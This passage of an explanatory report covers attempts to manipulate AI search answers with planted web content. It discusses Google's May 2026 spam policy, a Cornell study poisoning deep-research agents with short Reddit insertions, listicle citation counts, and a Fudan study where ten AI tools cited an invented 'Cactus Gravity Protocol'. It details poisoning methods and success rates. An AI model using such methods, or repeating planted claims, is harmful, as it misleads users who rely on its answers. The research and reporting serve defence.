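Planted claims may be harder to take to court than these cases. Starbuck and Wolf River Electric complain of false statements about themselves, but someone who bought the gummies would need a different legal claim and proof that the answer caused a loss. Google could also argue that it only passed on what another website said, which would be strongest when the AI copies a page almost word for word, as it did with Germain's.

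## Company responses and later tests, February to November 2026

Until courts settle who is liable for an AI answer, stopping planted claims is mostly up to the companies. Germain recalled in Scientific American that when he contacted Google and OpenAI about his test, they told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. He accepted that neither company wants its tools manipulated, since bad answers hurt business. But many of the critics he spoke to thought the companies weren't doing enough, and he complained that it had taken a journalist to get the problem more attention.

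Google encourages people to ask narrow questions, so the companies' other reply, that nobody asks about hot-dog-eating journalists, is a poor general defence. In a clip that On Point played in May, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, introduced a bigger search box and praised users for asking questions "in all their super specific and detailed glory". Her example was a request for a day's hiking nearby with great views, dog-friendly trails and a lunch spot with convenient parking. Few pages match all these criteria, and a café that wanted the hikers' business could write one that does.

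Query fan-out might protect a request like Reid's by finding independent pages about the trails and the restaurants. It could not protect a question about the hula-hooping officers, because there were no independent pages about them to find.

### The spam policy change of 15 May

Google changed its spam policy on Friday 15 May 2026. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* prints the old and new wording together. The old policy defined spam as techniques used to "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into ranking content highly". The new one refers to "featuring content prominently" and gives two examples, the old aim of ranking content highly and "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

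The new wording also covers the many pages that get into AI answers without ranking on the first page of ordinary results.

Some coverage treated the change as a crackdown prompted by the BBC. In *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, Ticong (2026) wrote that Google was trying to police a growing problem after the BBC investigation, but also reported Google's statement that it had only clarified rules it already enforced. PPC Land (2026) quoted the same explanation from the official changelog.

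The evidence that Germain's article led Google to change its policy is mainly the order of events. The change came about twelve weeks after the BBC published the article. Germain mentioned that order on On Point, but he didn't cite anyone at Google who connected the two. There are other plausible reasons for the timing. According to PPC Land, people in the search industry, including Lily Ray, had been complaining about self-ranking lists in AI Overviews since May 2025. The same changelog entry also announced Google's guide to appearing in its AI features, which gave Google an obvious reason to state the limits at the same time. The BBC article may have sped up the change, but nothing Google has published shows that it did.

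Germain told On Point that on the day of the policy change he found somebody else "doing the exact same thing", but he didn't describe the claim. One example on the first day can't show that the new wording failed, because editing a policy page doesn't change search results. But if Google was already enforcing this rule, as its own account holds, it was still missing cases three months after a well-publicised warning.

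### What a penalty can reach

A site that breaks the spam rules may rank lower or disappear from Google's results. Google finds violations with automated systems and sometimes with human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. Removing a site should also keep it out of AI Overviews. This would work against a company blog full of self-ranking lists, but it would have no direct effect on ChatGPT, which Google's policy doesn't cover.

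Press releases and sponsored articles are harder to deal with. One of Google's rules restricts outside material that a site publishes mainly to let it benefit from the site's ranking, but the rule exempts press release services and advertorials meant for a publication's own readers. The answers about hair transplants and gold drew on such pages. Google could still treat a page like this as spam if someone wrote it to manipulate AI answers, but it would have to judge the writer's purpose.

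*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) argues that honest optimisation and manipulation work the same way but differ in intent, so a filter can't reliably tell them apart by looking for factual errors, hidden instructions or strange wording. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) says that a strict filter may punish small firms that describe their products honestly, while a loose one favours whoever can publish the most.

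### Thirteen words in a Reddit thread

A penalty is even less suitable when the planted text is on someone else's site. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech studied this problem in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They tested three open-source deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. The agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

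The team gave the agents 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as antivirus software, brunch and how to cancel Comcast. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. The agents also kept retrieving the same few pages when the wording of a question changed. An attacker could therefore pick a popular thread and add a comment, without knowing what any user would ask.

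Zhang and colleagues used software to intercept search results on their way to the agent and add about 13 words to the snippet from one page, so they didn't have to post anything online. In one run, they added a sentence recommending Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant that doesn't exist, to the snippet from a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then called it "highly recommended", alongside real restaurants.

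The altered page reached the agents in 57 to 76 percent of runs. When it did, the report named the planted business or product 38 to 51 percent of the time. Across all runs, the agents named the planted item in 22 to 37 percent of reports, which is still a high rate for a single sentence. *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers*, a post by the marketing agency Truelogic (2026), mistakenly gave the 38 to 51 percent range as a share of all sessions, and the paper's abstract is also unclear on this point.

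How often a planted claim got into the reports depended on its subject. When a search returned the altered page, a fake roadside assistance company got into 45 to 100 percent of reports, depending on the agent, but a fake cryptocurrency got into at most 30 percent. After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already trying this on their forum. The team then ran 460 supplement questions through Co-STORM, and 10 percent of the reports named a compound the team had made up.

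None of these attacks involved a product that most people use. The team could only examine which pages two commercial tools cited, OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini-deep-research) and Gemini Deep Research (a preview version from December 2025). Public posting sites made up 12.1 percent of Gemini's citations but only three of OpenAI's 748. This evidence does not fully support 404 Media's headline, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A real comment would also have to get past Reddit's moderators and into a search index, steps that the simulation skipped.

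The team looked at several defences. Filters that search for garbled text failed because the planted sentences read more smoothly than ordinary posts. Comparing the finished reports with clean ones didn't help either, because one extra recommendation barely changes a report.

Blocking public posting sites stopped the attack. Zhang and colleagues say that this makes the reports worse, but the average quality score only fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue, reasonably, that the score doesn't capture the value of first-hand advice, but that means they haven't measured most of the loss. They also considered having a language model screen each snippet. They calculated that this would take 7 to 11 percent more model calls if it covered only public posting sites, but reported no detection rate. Screening may work better than the paper's pessimistic conclusion suggests.

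Google can't practically remove Reddit from search because of one comment, so it would have to ignore that comment or rely on Reddit's moderators to delete it.

### Spam updates and Lily Ray's counts

Google also releases spam updates, which are changes to its automated detection. One started on 24 June, according to Truelogic, and Search Engine Roundtable reported on 26 June that it had finished. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* treated the rule on AI answers as one of those being enforced, but added that Google hadn't explained how it would do so. Two more spam updates had followed by early October, making four in 2026.

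Outsiders have to measure the effect on AI answers themselves. In the twelve weeks to February, Peec AI had found no sign that AI search tools were correcting for self-ranking lists. Ray then checked 100 "best" searches for business products and services on three dates between April and June (*Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, 2026). She used Ahrefs data to see which pages each AI Overview cited and which brands it recommended. HighDegree (2026), summarizing her results, noted that Google was still citing self-ranking lists about as often as before. But when an overview cited one, it left the list's publisher out of its recommendations 69 percent of the time.

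Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reported on 5 October that citations of self-ranking lists had dropped by 38 percent in Ray's autumn test. Ray again used 100 business software searches, and the overviews that cited a self-ranking list now left out its publisher 83 percent of the time. Since citations had held steady in the June round, most of the drop probably came over the summer. The timing fits the spam updates, but Google could also have changed its models or its ranking in those months.

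Ray has a commercial interest in the subject. Besides her job at Amsive, she runs a search consultancy and has spent much of 2026 helping companies that Google had penalised, a service that is easier to sell when marketers fear penalties. Her sample is also small. If each round included about 40 overviews that cited a self-ranking list, chance could explain the rise from 69 to 83 percent. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* gives some support for the drop in citations. It reported a 30 percent fall in one month from a set of over 2 million citations, although Seer is a marketing agency too.

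A seller left out of the overview can still influence it through the list it published. The seller chose which rivals to include and how to describe them, and the overview may use those descriptions. It is also unclear how often these sellers would have been left out if they had never published a list, because many of them may be obscure.

Ray's searches were about markets with well-known products, and Search Engine Journal reported that the recommendations consistently went to the established leaders. Her results are reassuring for someone choosing a common business program, but they are weak evidence about the kind of gap Germain used, where a search has no established leader to find, as with accounting software for farriers.

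### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the closest thing to a full-scale repeat of Germain's test. They used ten tools through the ordinary public interfaces in March and April, before Google changed its policy, and published the results in October in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They gave no model versions and called Google's product only "Google AI", so the results can't be tied to a particular release.

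The team first asked the tools 120 questions to learn which websites each one tended to cite. They then tried to open accounts on 22 publishing platforms connected with those sites, and found it fairly easy to join and post on 15 of them. They wrote 27 articles, covering three subjects on nine platforms. The subjects were the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented method for reducing bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks; whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years; and an invented split keyboard.

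Eight of the ten tools cited an article about the protocol within a week. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao did so on the first day, while ChatGPT took several days. The table counts only answers from the day each tool first cited one of the articles onward.

| Tool | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Doubao | 30 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
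| Wenxin | 16 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 | 2 of 33 |
| Kimi | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Perplexity | 13 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Yuanbao | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | never cited | none |
| Qwen | never cited | none |

This design fixes several weaknesses in Germain's. Before posting, the researchers checked that neither the tools nor ordinary web searches returned anything about the protocol. They put distinctive details in the articles, such as a 94.7 percent reduction in bubbles, so they could recognise their own material in an answer. They also asked the same questions every day and published the failures.

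Citing a page didn't always mean repeating its claims. Google AI and ChatGPT, made by the two companies whose products had repeated Germain's ranking, together repeated a planted detail in only 4 of 53 answers. That doesn't mean the tools had improved since February, because the researchers looked for particular names and figures, which an answer could omit while still treating the protocol as real.

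Far fewer tools cited the articles on the other two subjects. Three cited those about programmers and three cited those about the keyboard, but ChatGPT and Google AI cited neither set. The articles about programmers had to compete with plenty of existing writing about AI and programming jobs. This can't fully explain the result for the keyboard, which was just as fictional as the protocol. The type of question may also have mattered. Only the planted pages could answer a question about what the Cactus Gravity Protocol is, while a question about which keyboard to buy has many real answers. Liu and colleagues didn't separate these explanations.

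Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, summed up the two weaker results by writing that other topics "mostly didn't land". But a further test in the same paper had stronger results. The team invented ten more subjects, including a toy, a bookstore and a late-night soymilk stall, and published three posts about each. At least one tool picked up nine of the ten. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4 percent cited a planted post and 28.8 percent repeated a planted detail. The one failure was a scented storage box, apparently because the tools misread its name.

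The choice of website also mattered. In a separate test with little-known travel destinations, the researchers put 40 posts on their own WordPress site, and no tool cited any of them within a week. AI tools repeated Germain's claims less than a day after he published a single post on his own site. His site may have had some advantage, or less may have been written about his subject, since the destinations were real places that other people had written about. His result doesn't show that a post on any new website would work.

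A chatbot can keep citing a planted page after it is deleted. The team took down all 27 articles after the eleventh day, and Doubao was still citing the ones about the protocol four days later.

They also paid a Chinese GEO service $14 to promote an invented medical imaging technique. The service published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its made-up terms. A single purchase tested on a single tool doesn't show how often such services succeed.

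Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten providers. Six, including those behind ChatGPT and Google AI, acknowledged the report and said they would consider it in future work on their products.
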